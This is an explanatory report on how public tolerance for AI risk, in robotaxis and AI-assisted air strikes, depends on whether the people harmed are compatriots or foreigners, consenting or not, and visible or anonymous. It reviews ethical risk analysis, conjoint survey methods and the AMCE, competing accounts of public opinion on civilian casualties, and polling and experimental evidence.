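# How public tolerance for AI risk depends on who bears the harm

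## Who bears a risk, and how surveys measure what people will tolerate

Public tolerance for AI risk is people's willingness to accept a use of artificial intelligence that might harm someone. Researchers measure it through approval in surveys, choices between options, and behaviour such as riding in a self-driving car. Tolerance depends partly on the size of the risk and the benefits of the technology. It also depends on who the risk bearers are. These are the people who would suffer the harm, whether or not they chose the risk or benefit from it. Much of the evidence comes from research on war and road traffic, where machines already play a part in decisions that can kill people.

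### Who gains, who decides and who is exposed

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, hits and kills a pedestrian crossing a street in her own city. The operating company earns the fares, and its passengers get their rides. The company decided to put the car on the road, and a regulator allowed it. The pedestrian bore the risk, though she also benefited from a safer street if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers.

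In the other case, an air force uses an AI system to sift surveillance data and suggest targets. An officer approves one, and the strike kills a civilian in the house next door. The attacking country gains a military advantage and perhaps some safety for its own soldiers. Its commanders make the decision, and its voters share in it indirectly. The civilian is a foreigner who had no part in it.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) starts from the same division. The analyst first sorts everyone concerned into the risk-exposed (the risk bearers), the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person can hold several roles. A robotaxi passenger, for example, both benefits from the ride and shares the risk. Hansson and his co-author Hermansson also drew up seven questions about how the parties relate to one another. Here they are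 in paraphrase, with rough answers for the two cases.

| Question | Pedestrian and robotaxi | Civilian and strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How far do the risk bearers benefit from their own exposure? | Somewhat, if the cars are safer than human drivers | Rarely |
| 2. Do the risks and benefits fall fairly? | Open to dispute: riders get the convenience, everyone on the street shares the danger | Hard to defend, unless the strike also protects the civilian |
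| 3. Could redistribution or compensation reduce the unfairness? | Yes, for example through insurance or lower speeds | Only in part, for example through payments to relatives |
| 4. How much do the risk bearers decide about the exposure? | Little, beyond voting for the officials who license the cars | Nothing |
| 5. Can they get the relevant information? | Partly; the company holds much of it | Seldom; a warning may also alert the target |
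| 6. Are there risk bearers whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as small children | Yes, most of them |
| 7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure? | Yes | Yes |

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply all seven questions to a new type of nuclear plant. They point out that money offered under question 3 can look like a bribe, which is one reason to consider benefits in kind. Question 6 includes future generations. Question 7 also concerns trust, since decision-makers who profit from other people's exposure to the risk may lose credibility and, with it, public cooperation.

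*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky biological experiments, reports Hansson's position that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Without this exception, nobody could drive down a street, since driving exposes others to risk without their permission. Robotaxis could plausibly meet Hansson's test in a city where they reduce the number of crashes. A strike on foreign soil would be unlikely to meet it, because the civilians at risk are not members of the system that produces the benefit.

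Exposure to risk can also shift without anyone noticing. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes an example from a patent for automated cars. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other, edges away from the truck, presumably because a collision with the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and neither group would have agreed to this. Goodall thinks the public might accept it if manufacturers explained openly how the software apportions risk and why.

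All of this concerns what would be fair. To test whether people's tolerance actually matches what is fair, researchers need properties of the risk bearer that they can vary in a survey.

### Nationality, consent and visibility

Three such properties recur in the research. *Nationality* is whether the risk bearer belongs to the same country as the people whose tolerance is measured, so the same victim can be a compatriot to one public and a foreigner to another. *Consent* is whether the risk bearer took on the risk knowingly and could have avoided it. It covers much of what Hansson's questions 4 to 6 are about, but its two conditions don't always occur together, since someone can know all about a danger and still be unable to avoid it.

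*Visibility* is how much the people judging a risk notice the harm, and whether they see it as the fate of a particular person or as a number. In guidance that Goodall cites, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million, a figure meant for ranking safety projects. Goodall remarks that most people would not use such a figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. The miners are highly visible, but they are also almost certain to die without help, which is the difference Goodall had in mind. The example therefore mixes the effect of visibility with that of near-certain death.

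Real cases mix them all the time. The typical pattern, seen from the country that uses the technology, looks something like this:

| Risk bearer | Nationality | Consent | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi passenger | Usually a compatriot | Yes | High |
| Pedestrian in the robotaxi's path | Usually a compatriot | No | High |
| Volunteer soldier of the attacking country | Compatriot | Yes, to military risk in general | High |
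| Civilian near a target abroad | Foreigner | No | Often low |

If a public tolerates the civilian's death more readily than the soldier's, the reason could be consent, nationality or visibility, because the two deaths differ in all three. The civilian and the pedestrian are alike in consent, but they still differ in nationality and visibility, and one dies in war while the other dies in traffic. Some real cases combine these properties differently. A robotaxi can hit a foreign tourist, an interpreter abroad can sign up to work with another country's army, and a strike can kill one of the attacking country's own citizens. These cases are too unusual to support a general comparison, so researchers use hypothetical ones.

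### Polls, vignettes and conjoint experiments

In an *opinion poll*, researchers ask a sample of people the same question and report the share who give each answer. With a good sample, this is the best way to learn how many people say they accept something, but it is a poor way to learn why. If 40% approve of AI-assisted strikes, that figure alone does not show whether they would still approve if the people at risk were from their own country.

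In a *vignette experiment*, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a short scenario. Half might read that a strike endangers foreign aid workers and half that it endangers aid workers from their own country, with every other word the same. Because assignment is random, a difference in average approval beyond sampling error comes from the change in wording. But the wording can suggest things the researchers didn't intend. Respondents who read "foreign" may picture people who had no choice about the risk and whose harm won't be filmed, so the measured effect of nationality would partly reflect consent and visibility. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, call this problem masking.

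A *conjoint experiment* reduces masking by stating several features at once and randomising all of them. Respondents usually see a table with two options side by side. They choose one, rate each, or do both, then repeat the task with new random combinations. The method grew out of mathematical psychology in the 1960s and spread through market research before political scientists took it up. Dill and Schubiger's *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* combined the two designs in a survey of 3,000 Americans.

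Bansak and colleagues showed 503 online respondents 15 pairs of imaginary candidates for the US presidency, with each candidate described by ten attributes. That produced 15,090 candidate profiles, out of more than 200,000 possible ones. These are too few to compare every combination with every other, so analysts look at one attribute at a time and average over the rest.

### From choices to an AMCE

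That averaging usually produces the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. The AMCE is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature moves from a baseline level to another level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the calculation as changing one feature while holding the others fixed, then averaging over all possible combinations of the other features.

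Every number in this example is invented. One hundred respondents each see five pairs of AI programmes with equal benefits and pick the programme they would rather accept from each pair. The programmes differ in who bears the risk (compatriots or foreigners) and in whether those people agreed to it. The 500 pairs contain 1,000 programmes, and each of the four combinations of these traits appears 250 times.

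| Risk bearers | Consent | Shown | Chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatriots | Agreed | 250 | 140 | 56% |
| Compatriots | Not asked | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| Foreigners | Agreed | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Foreigners | Not asked | 250 | 130 | 52% |

Respondents chose 280 of the 500 programmes that put foreigners at risk (56%) and 220 of the 500 that put compatriots at risk (44%). With compatriots as the baseline, the AMCE of "foreigners" is 56 − 44 = +12 percentage points. For consent, they chose 42% of the "not asked" programmes and 58% of the "agreed" ones, so with "agreed" as the baseline, the AMCE of "not asked" is −16 points. The percentages themselves are marginal means, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as how favourably people view options with a given feature, ignoring all other features.

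Written out in full, the nationality effect is a weighted average of two gaps. Foreigners fare 4 points "better" than compatriots where the risk bearers agreed (60 − 56) and 20 points where nobody asked them (52 − 32). Each situation makes up half of the programmes:

AMCE = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 points

### What an AMCE leaves open

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can point the opposite way from what the majority prefers, even when every respondent chooses rationally. The +12 therefore does not establish that most people would rather foreigners bore the risk.

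A second invented case shows how. The programmes now differ in whether compatriots or foreigners bear the risk and in whether expected deaths are low or high, and all four combinations are equally common. Sixty of 100 respondents choose the programme with fewer expected deaths, and if the two are level, they choose the one that puts compatriots at risk. The other forty choose the programme that puts foreigners at risk and use deaths only to break ties. Anyone who faces two identical programmes chooses at random.

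Across all possible pairs, each of the sixty chooses a programme that endangers foreigners 37.5% of the time and one that endangers compatriots 62.5% of the time, an effect of −25 percentage points. Each of the forty chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, an effect of +50. The AMCE is the average across all respondents, 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = +5 points. This means that endangering foreigners rather than compatriots makes a programme more likely to be chosen on average, although 60% of the respondents would, other things equal, rather spare foreigners.

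Bansak and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the argument, grant that a positive AMCE does not imply a majority preference, but they deny that this is a defect. The average effect in any experiment combines the direction of people's reactions with their strength, and they argue that both matter. Strength matters in practice because real options nearly always differ in several ways at once, so a strong preference will decide more choices than a mild one that only breaks ties. In a forced choice, the AMCE gives the resulting change in an option's expected share of the choices, which is often what a politician wants to know.

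Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about which quantity deserves attention. In studies of tolerance for AI risk, an AMCE can show that the nationality of the victims affects people's choices, but it cannot by itself show that most people value foreign lives less. To show that, researchers have to ask about the preference directly or use bounds like those that Abramson and colleagues derive for the share of respondents who prefer a feature. Estimating separate AMCEs for subgroups can also reveal a split that the average hides.

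The effect also depends on the levels the researchers offer. If expected deaths can be 2 or 3 a year, many respondents will barely notice the attribute, but if they can be 2 or 2,000, deaths will settle nearly every pair in which they differ, and nationality will affect choices much less. A finding that "deaths matter more than nationality" may therefore depend a good deal on the range of deaths offered. Market researchers have known this for decades. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, treat the influence of the range as common knowledge. They also found that adding intermediate levels makes an attribute look more important even when the range stays the same.

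The measured effect of one attribute also depends on the mix of the other attributes. In the first invented example, agreed and imposed risks were equally common. If 90% of real programmes imposed the risk without asking, and the rival options stayed as they were, the nationality effect would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 18.4 points instead of 12. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed made all levels equally likely. They also reanalysed a study in which being a woman seemed to make almost no difference to candidates for the US Congress (−0.09 points). When they weighted the imaginary candidates to resemble real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

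To separate the effect of a risk bearer's nationality from that of consent, an experimenter needs cases in which foreigners agreed to the danger, and these seldom occur. Researchers can exclude absurd combinations, such as a civilian who volunteers to live beside a target, but each exclusion makes nationality and consent slightly more correlated again.

A forced choice also measures only relative tolerance. The four shares in the first table average 50%, and would even if every respondent found every programme repugnant. To learn whether people would accept a programme at all, researchers need to ask respondents for ratings or let them reject both programmes.

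### Stated tolerance and behaviour

What people say they would tolerate may differ from what they do. A respondent who approves of robotaxis in a survey does not have to ride in one or cross the street in front of one. Some respondents will hide views that sound callous, such as caring less about foreigners, although Bansak and colleagues cite early evidence that conjoint tables reduce this problem by presenting the sensitive attribute alongside others. Respondents also receive facts about the victims that a newspaper reader might never see. The most encouraging check that Bansak and colleagues report comes from Switzerland, where certain conjoint designs came close to the results of real votes on citizenship applications. Vignettes in the same study got the direction of the effects right but understated their size. However, those votes resembled the survey task, since voters also read descriptions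 of individuals and accepted or rejected them. Hardly anyone votes on a particular air strike. People may instead protest, punish the government at the next election, or pay no attention, and the Swiss results are weak evidence about whether surveys predict any of these responses.

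## Four accounts of how the public weighs harm to others

Scholars have long argued over whether Americans care about the foreign civilians their military kills and, if so, why. In a Cornell dissertation summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, Stephen Roblin sorts the answers into four accounts of what drives opinion (the tribal, strategic, legal and moral public) and defends the last. The backdrop was a 2021 New York Times investigation in which Azmat Khan and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon documents and visited dozens of strike sites. They found that the military routinely failed to distinguish civilians from combatants and rarely faced consequences for these failures. The next year the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered new measures to reduce and investigate civilian harm. Whether voters press a government to take such measures depends on what they consider when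 they hear about civilian deaths.

### The tribal public

On this account, people give a foreigner's death less weight simply because the victim is foreign, even without a military reason or any hostility. *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Johns and Davies, 2019) describes one mechanism that psychologists propose, infrahumanisation, which is an implicit tendency to regard members of another group as lacking some essentially human characteristics. Because the tendency is implicit, someone can sincerely believe that all lives are equal and still be less troubled by a death abroad.

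This account is attractive mainly because it assumes little knowledge or effort from voters. Hanania (2018), in *Moral Psychology and Support for the Use of Force*, expects ordinary people to fall back on prejudices and moral intuitions, and argues against the idea of a rational, strategic public. People have little reason to study foreign policy, since one vote hardly changes anything, and they save mental effort where they can. Whether the victims are "our people" is about the easiest cue to use, and headlines usually include it.

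Johns and Davies also discuss proportional numbing, in which deaths matter less to people when they make up a small fraction of a large group. A hundred deaths in a force of 5,000 soldiers are 2% of it, while a hundred deaths in a country of 40 million are 0.00025%. This could make the public more sensitive to the deaths of its own soldiers than to those of foreign civilians, but it isn't really a tribal mechanism. If the home country is just as large, a hundred civilian deaths there are just as small a fraction, so numbing alone wouldn't make the public mind them more than foreign civilian deaths.

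It would count against the tribal account if people were equally tolerant of the same harm to foreigners and to compatriots, with the military stakes held constant. Evidence that people care somewhat about foreigners would not be enough because, as Johns and Davies point out, most reasons for discounting foreign deaths imply that the public is less sensitive to them, not that it is completely insensitive.

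Researchers also have to say in advance which group they mean. An American may side with crime victims at home and with soldiers abroad, and a motorist may feel little kinship with cyclists. If researchers can redefine the group after seeing the answers, they can make any answer fit the account.

### The strategic public

The strategic public asks whether a war can be won and what its own side will lose. Dill and Schubiger, who call this the instrumental logic, describe it as the prevailing theory of American opinion on war. The expected benefit is achieving the war's goals, and the main loss is the deaths of American soldiers, though some scholars also count money. Mounting casualties did not always reduce support for the Iraq war. In *Success Matters*, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver argue from that war that the public cares about casualties but, under the right conditions, will keep supporting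 an operation even when they are high.

A simplified version of the calculation is:

support = pV − cL

Here p is the chance of winning, V is how much the public values winning, L is the number of its own soldiers who die, and c is the weight it puts on each death. Scholars in this tradition add that c falls as p rises, because people find losses easier to bear in a war they expect to win.

Foreign civilian deaths don't appear in the formula, but they can reduce support by lowering p. According to Johns and Davies, disregard for civilian lives can weaken international backing and deepen grievances in the country under attack, and the public may read a high toll as a sign that the war is going badly. If V is 100 and a bloody strike cuts the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.55, support falls by 5 units. If V is only 20, it falls by 1. A strategic public would therefore mind civilian deaths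 most in the wars it most wants to win, which is not what we would expect if people cared about the victims themselves.

*Moral Character or Character of War?* (Valentino, 2016) argues that the United States stopped attacking civilian populations on a large scale partly for strategic reasons. In September 1945, 54% of Americans agreed that the country should have dropped the two atomic bombs on cities as it did, and 5% would have used none. When Valentino repeated the question in 2012 in nearly identical words, the figures were 30.2% and 19.8%. Valentino accepts that moral views have shifted somewhat, but gives two other reasons for the change in US conduct. Military leaders came to believe that killing civilians usually backfires, and so few Americans have died in recent wars that there is less temptation to end them quickly by attacking cities. If this is right, some of the restraint could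 disappear in a war that killed more Americans.

The same reasoning applies to weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* starts from the premise that military deaths reduce support for wars and for the leaders who wage them. If so, drones should make the use of force more popular, and critics worry that leaders will then authorise wars too readily.

The strategic account would be weakened if support fell as foreign deaths rose, even though respondents believed that the chance of success, the allies' backing and their own side's losses would stay the same. This is hard to show because respondents may not believe what they read in the survey. They could reasonably doubt, for example, that 2,000 civilian deaths would have no effect on the war.

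### The legal public

On the legal account, as Inkstick summarises it, Americans have heard human rights campaigns and legal arguments about war for decades and have learned to judge wars by what the law allows, so news of unlawful killing should reduce their support. Dill and Schubiger write that since roughly the 1991 Gulf War, law has guided the selection of targets in US command centres, soldiers train in the laws of war, and policymakers increasingly use legal language to justify force to the public. They suggest that this exposure may have led the public to internalise parts of the law, but they did not test whether it had.

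This doesn't require anyone to know the Geneva Conventions. In Dill and Schubiger's survey, 7% of respondents claimed to know a lot about the rules of war, 45% said they knew that such rules existed but not what they demanded, and 22% had never heard of them. If law shapes these people's opinions, it must do so mostly through a general sense of what armies may and may not do.

Three rules give the account its content:

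- *Distinction*: armies may attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. This includes noncombatant immunity.
- *Necessity*: they must keep unintended civilian deaths as low as possible.
- *Proportionality*: those deaths must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

Together, these rules lead to distinctive predictions. A worker in an enemy munitions factory remains a civilian, so a legal public should want to protect that worker as much as it would a baker. It should also apply the same standards to both sides, whether or not the war is just. And it should tolerate more incidental deaths when the target matters more.

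Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, argue that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, call the public's commitment to this norm "shallow". Their dispute is about the norm's strength. People could hold even a strong norm for moral reasons rather than because of the law.

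Two findings would count against the legal account. One is that people ignore a distinction the law treats as decisive, such as the one between military and civilian targets. The other is that people follow the rules equally well whether or not they have been exposed to legal arguments, which would suggest that they learned the rules elsewhere or never had to learn them.

### The moral public

Roblin thinks people judge their military by the same moral instincts they use whenever someone harms a bystander. In this theory, which Roblin calls "inside-out", concern for foreign victims is "internal to the human mind/brain", as Inkstick quotes the dissertation, and does not come from legal education or advocacy.

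Most people would blame a driver who runs someone over on purpose more than one who saw the danger and drove on anyway. They would blame both more than a driver whose brakes failed without warning, even though the victim dies in all three cases. If people judge air strikes the same way, the intent behind a death should affect their support for a strike even when they know nothing about the law. Roblin's experiments vary intent for this reason.

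Roblin gives the example of Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees. Support for the war fell sharply after CBS broadcast photographs of the abuse in 2004, which Roblin attributes to revulsion at cruelty towards people who could not defend themselves. The general idea also has some historical support, since early Chinese and medieval Islamic rules of war protected the innocent long before modern human rights advocacy. The laws of war may themselves have grown out of widely shared moral feelings.

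Roblin's account differs from what Dill and Schubiger call the moral logic, which they take from reductive individualism, a philosophical theory in which civilians become liable to harm to the extent that they contribute to an unjust war. On that theory, a munitions worker is a more acceptable victim than a baker. Roblin's moral public might agree, but the account does not require it, so evidence against one account is not necessarily evidence against the other.

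A harder problem is that moral intuitions may be bad at large numbers. Slovic (2009) raises this problem in *Can International Law Stop Genocide When Our Moral Intuitions Fail Us?*. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Our failed response to genocide* attributes it to empathy, which is strongest for a single person. A moral public could therefore react strongly to one murdered prisoner but weakly to 10,000 deaths from bombing, and its weak reaction would look much like that of a tribal public. The change in opinion on Hiroshima between 1945 and 2012 is also hard to explain, since innate intuitions can hardly have changed in that time. Roblin could answer that the intuitions stayed the same while fear and anger stopped overriding them. That may be true, but the account would then need a separate theory of when people follow their intuitions.

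The account would fail if respondents judged the same act differently at home and abroad even when the intent and foreseeable harm were the same. It would also fail if intent made no difference once respondents knew the acts were equally lawful.

### What each account predicts

Roblin's four accounts concern war. This report, not the scholars who developed them, extends them to self-driving cars and AI in general. For cars and other civilian AI, the strategic public's "victory" becomes the benefit people expect from the technology, and "our side" becomes themselves, their families or their country. The legal public would rely on traffic law, product liability or medical rules instead of the Geneva Conventions. People have not had decades to learn norms specific to AI, so the legal account is most useful where AI enters a field that already has rules.

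The table gives the predicted change in tolerance when one property of the risk bearers changes and everything else, including the number of deaths, stays the same.

| Account | Foreigners become compatriots | Unwilling people become willing | Anonymous people become named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal | Falls | No change, unless volunteering makes an outsider "one of us" | Falls for foreigners if the details humanise them; may rise if the details stress that they are foreign |
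| Strategic | Falls if their deaths count as losses to one's own side | No change, unless it affects success or the respondent's own exposure | No change, unless publicity damages the cause |
| Legal | No change between civilians | In war, no change if legal status is the same; elsewhere, rises where the law recognises consent | No change |
| Moral | No change | Rises | Falls if empathy drives the intuition; no change if only intent does |

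Several of these entries depend on assumptions. The laws of war protect civilians whatever their nationality, but domestic law can give citizens extra rights against their own government, and a legal public might have absorbed those rights too. The "no change" entry for the moral public assumes that its intuitions are impartial. If people feel they owe more to those close to them, the moral account also predicts a national gap.

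Roblin's account, as Inkstick describes it, does not include consent. The prediction about consent comes from the idea of a bystander, who by definition didn't join in. Unlike a pedestrian on the pavement, a passenger who chooses a robotaxi has accepted some danger. The laws of war, by contrast, class both a conscript and a volunteer as combatants, even though only the volunteer chose to serve. *Janina Dill publishes article Inconstant Care*, a notice from the Oxford research centre ELAC, lists soldiers' perceived consent as one of three possible bases for people's views on whether soldiers or foreign civilians should bear the harm. The other two are self-interest and nationalism, which correspond roughly to the strategic and tribal accounts.

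As for names, a news story can humanise a foreigner whom readers would otherwise overlook. Johns and Davies mention a report of a bride among the civilians killed at a wedding. On the tribal account, such a story should affect readers more when the victims are foreigners than when they are compatriots, whom readers already see as fully human. The moral account gives no obvious reason to expect a larger effect for foreigners. A public that cared only about the law would treat the bride and an unnamed guest alike.

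Some AI risks, such as a worldwide catastrophe, would endanger everyone. Respondents cannot accept such a risk for foreigners alone, so the tribal account predicts little about how they weigh the total harm. It could still predict whose warnings they believe or which country they want to build the system first.

### Where a survey could not decide

Research on war most often compares a country's own soldiers with foreign civilians. This comparison cannot distinguish the tribal account from the strategic one, because both predict that people will protect the soldiers. Asking about an allied country's soldiers would help, since they are foreigners whose deaths weaken the war effort. So would asking about compatriots who have no part in the war, such as tourists, although the strategic account makes no firm prediction about them. Dill and Schubiger note that the research behind that account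 mostly concerns wars abroad that do not endanger American civilians.

The legal and moral accounts are just as hard to tell apart when the victims' nationality changes, because both predict that nationality won't affect how people weigh civilian deaths. Both also predict opposition to killing civilians on purpose. Their predictions differ more clearly for deaths that an attacker foresaw but did not want, which the law permits if the attack meets its other rules. If respondents know that two strikes are equally lawful but still object more to the one with foreseen deaths than to the one with accidental deaths, the moral account explains this better.

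Another test is to compare conscripts with volunteers. A moral public should be less willing to risk conscripts than volunteers, because conscripts had no choice. But a strategic public might be too, since a draft could take the respondents or their children next. Asking about conscripts in an allied army would remove most of that self-interest.

The finding that support falls when more foreign civilians die reveals the least about the public's motives. Dill and Schubiger derive this prediction from both the legal and the moral logic. A strategic public would react the same way if it thought the deaths made victory less likely, and even a tribal public can care a little about foreign civilians. To learn about motives, researchers need to know what makes support fall more or less.

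Real events seldom supply the missing comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US air force hit a civil defence bunker at Amiriyah in Iraq and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92% of Americans had heard about it, yet Johns and Davies report that polls showed no drop in support for the war. All four accounts fit this result. On a tribal account, support held because the victims were Iraqis, and on a strategic one, because the war was going well. Some people also claimed that the bunker served as an Iraqi command post, and Americans who believed this could have thought it a lawful target and seen the deaths as a mistake rather than as cruelty.

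## Nationality: compatriots and foreigners in drone strikes and war

The simplest evidence on nationality comes from polls about drone strikes on suspected terrorists. In March 2013 Gallup telephoned 1,020 American adults, a few weeks after Senator Rand Paul had spoken for 13 hours against the nominee to lead the CIA. Paul wanted the government to say whether it could use a drone to kill a US citizen on American soil. Davis and Newport (2013), in *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad*, report what share of respondents thought the government should launch such strikes:

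| Target | In other countries | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 65% | 25% |
| US citizens suspected of terrorism | 41% | 13% |

Support for strikes abroad was 24 points lower when the targets were citizens than when they were suspects in general. For strikes at home, it was 12 points lower. Location made a bigger difference, with support lower at home than abroad by 40 points for suspects in general and 28 points for citizens. Gallup split its sample in half so that nobody had already endorsed strikes abroad when answering about strikes at home. The margin of error for each half was 6 points, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large.

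The people at risk in this question are suspects, so the 24 points may not simply measure the extra value that Americans place on an American life. Respondents may have thought that a citizen accused of a crime should get a trial. The attorney general, Eric Holder, had just said that the president had no authority to use a drone to kill an American on US soil who was not engaged in combat. Location also complicates the comparison, since police can arrest a suspect in Ohio more easily than one in Yemen, and a missile fired at a house in Ohio would endanger American neighbours. Gallup's questions didn't mention neighbours, so respondents had to imagine who else might die.

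Two years later, *Americans approve of drone strikes on terrorists, poll finds* (Dilanian and Swanson, 2015) reported an AP-GfK survey of 1,077 adults in which nearly three-quarters found it acceptable to kill an American citizen abroad with a drone if that person had joined a terrorist organisation. Gallup had asked about a suspect, while AP-GfK asked about someone who had definitely joined, which removes the worry about killing an innocent person. Respondents may also see someone who has joined as less of a compatriot. "Acceptable" is also a lower bar than "should", because people can find a strike acceptable without wanting the government to carry it out. The polls also differed in date and method, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point difference between them is due to each change in wording.

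The AP-GfK poll also found that only 47% thought it appropriate to target terrorists overseas if innocent Americans might die. President Obama had just apologised for a strike in Pakistan that killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The pollsters did not ask the same question about foreign bystanders, so there is no figure to compare with the 47%. Dilanian and Swanson also cite the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that support for strikes fell below half when respondents saw evidence of errors and civilian casualties. Americans may therefore dislike killing bystanders of any nationality. Researchers need experiments to find out whether Americans mind more when the bystanders are American.

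### Esor: 3,000 Americans judge a fictional war

The most detailed experiment on how Americans weigh deaths in war is Dill and Schubiger's survey, which YouGov ran in August 2017. Respondents first read that the United States had invaded Esor, a fictional country whose government tolerated terrorists. One group read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, another read that there was no sign of such a plan, and a control group read nothing about whether an attack was planned. Everyone then compared five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war, choosing one option from each pair and rating both from 1 to 7.

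The attacks varied in target, in contribution to victory, in expected civilian deaths and in how much those civilians helped Esor's war effort. The strategies varied in casualties among US troops, Esor's troops and Esor's civilians, in economic cost and in the chance of winning. These are the main effects on the probability that respondents chose an option:

| Task | Change | AMCE, percentage points |
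|---|---|---|
| Attack | Civilian deaths from 0–2 to 2,000–2,200 | −31 |
| Attack | Contribution to victory from insignificant to crucial | +20 |
| Attack | Target from a civilian politician to a military power plant | +10 |
| Attack | Target from a civilian politician to a military commander | +8 |
| Attack | Endangered civilians from no support for the war to vital support | No clear effect |
| Strategy | US military deaths from 200 to 200,000 | −33 |
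| Strategy | US military deaths from 200 to 20,000 | About −20 |
| Strategy | Foreign civilian deaths from 3,000 to 3,000,000 | About −20 |
| Strategy | Enemy military deaths from 200 to 200,000 | No clear effect |
| Strategy | Chance of winning from 40% to 80% | +13 |
| Strategy | Economic cost from 1% to 36% of GDP a year | −8 |

In the attack task, where no Americans were at risk, foreign civilian deaths influenced respondents' choices more than any other factor. Respondents also preferred military targets, and they protected munitions workers about as much as civilians who did nothing for the war. Both results match the law of war, although nobody had mentioned law to respondents. They did not clearly apply the legal rule of proportionality, since civilian deaths deterred them about as much whether the attack contributed more or less to victory.

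The reason for the war had little influence on how people wanted to fight it. Respondents who read about an imminent attack supported the invasion about 15 points more than the control group did on a 100-point scale, but they gave foreign civilian deaths about the same weight as other respondents did.

In the strategy task, where American soldiers were at risk, their deaths had the largest influence on people's choices. The chance of winning mattered less than the loss of life, and a better chance did not make respondents more willing to accept American casualties, so even here they did not behave quite as a strategic public should.

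### Why 150 to 1 is not a price per life

According to the table, 3,000,000 foreign civilian deaths put people off a strategy about as much as 20,000 US military deaths. Dividing one number by the other gives

3,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 150

It is tempting to conclude that Americans value one American as much as 150 foreigners. The experiment does not support this.

For a start, a good part of the 150 comes from the design. The levels offered for US troops were 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000. For civilians they were 3,000, 30,000, 300,000 and 3,000,000, so each civilian figure is 15 times the matching military one. Dill and Schubiger chose these scales to resemble past American wars, which killed far more foreign civilians than US soldiers. The ratio can be split accordingly:

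150 = 15 (the gap between the scales) × 10 (one step on the scale)

If respondents had cared equally about both groups but noticed only whether a figure was low or high compared with the others shown, the highest civilian figure would have had the same effect as the highest military one, and the same division would have given 15 to 1. Some respondents probably did read the tables this way, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 300,000 deaths and 3,000,000.

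The effect of each additional death also shrinks as the toll rises. A strategy loses about 20 points when American deaths rise from 200 to 20,000, or one point for every 990 deaths. It loses only about 12.5 more points over the next 180,000 deaths, or one for every 14,400. Even among American soldiers, then, a death in the lower range counts more than 14 times as much as one in the higher range.

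A better description might be that respondents react to multiples. Each tenfold increase costs roughly 10 points for soldiers (20 points over two steps) and 6.7 for civilians (20 points over three). On this assumption, the number of extra civilian deaths that put people off as much as one extra military death is

ratio = (10 ÷ 6.7) × (C ÷ M) ≈ 1.5 × C ÷ M

where C is the civilian toll so far and M the military toll so far. At the lowest levels in the survey, 3,000 civilians and 200 soldiers, the ratio is about 22. At 3,000,000 and 20,000 it is 225, and if the tolls are equal it is only 1.5. The same set of attitudes can therefore produce almost any ratio, depending on where one measures it.

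In the attack task, about 2,000 civilian deaths took 31 points off an option, more than 3,000,000 deaths did in the strategy task. The respondents and the victims' fictional country were the same in both tasks. Respondents judged each number of deaths against the other options in front of them, so the difference does not mean that they valued these civilians' lives less in the strategy task.

Finally, American soldiers and foreign civilians differ in consent and in value to the war effort as well as in nationality. Some people also feel a special duty to those who fight on their behalf, while others think soldiers should take risks to spare civilians. *Whose Life Is Worth More?* describes how states rank the lives of their soldiers, their own civilians and enemy noncombatants in a "death hierarchy". Dill and Schubiger's design includes American soldiers and enemy noncombatants, but no American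 civilians. It also includes enemy soldiers, on the same scale as American ones. Their deaths had no clear effect on people's choices, but killing enemy soldiers also helps to win the war.

Johns and Davies removed one of these problems by putting both groups on the same scale. About 2,600 British respondents read that an intervention would kill a given number of people, from 5 to 5,000, who were either British servicemen and women or civilians in "Country A". Support fell by 0.09 for each step up the ten-step scale of deaths when the dead were British soldiers and by about 0.05 when they were foreign civilians. At 5 to 10 deaths, it made no difference who died. The soldiers' deaths mattered about 1.8 times as much per step, close to the 1.5 in the calculation above. The two figures come from different countries and questions, and the difference between the British slopes was significant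 only at the 10% level, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a ratio of this size is much more believable than 150 to 1.

### The Iran experiment and the argument about it

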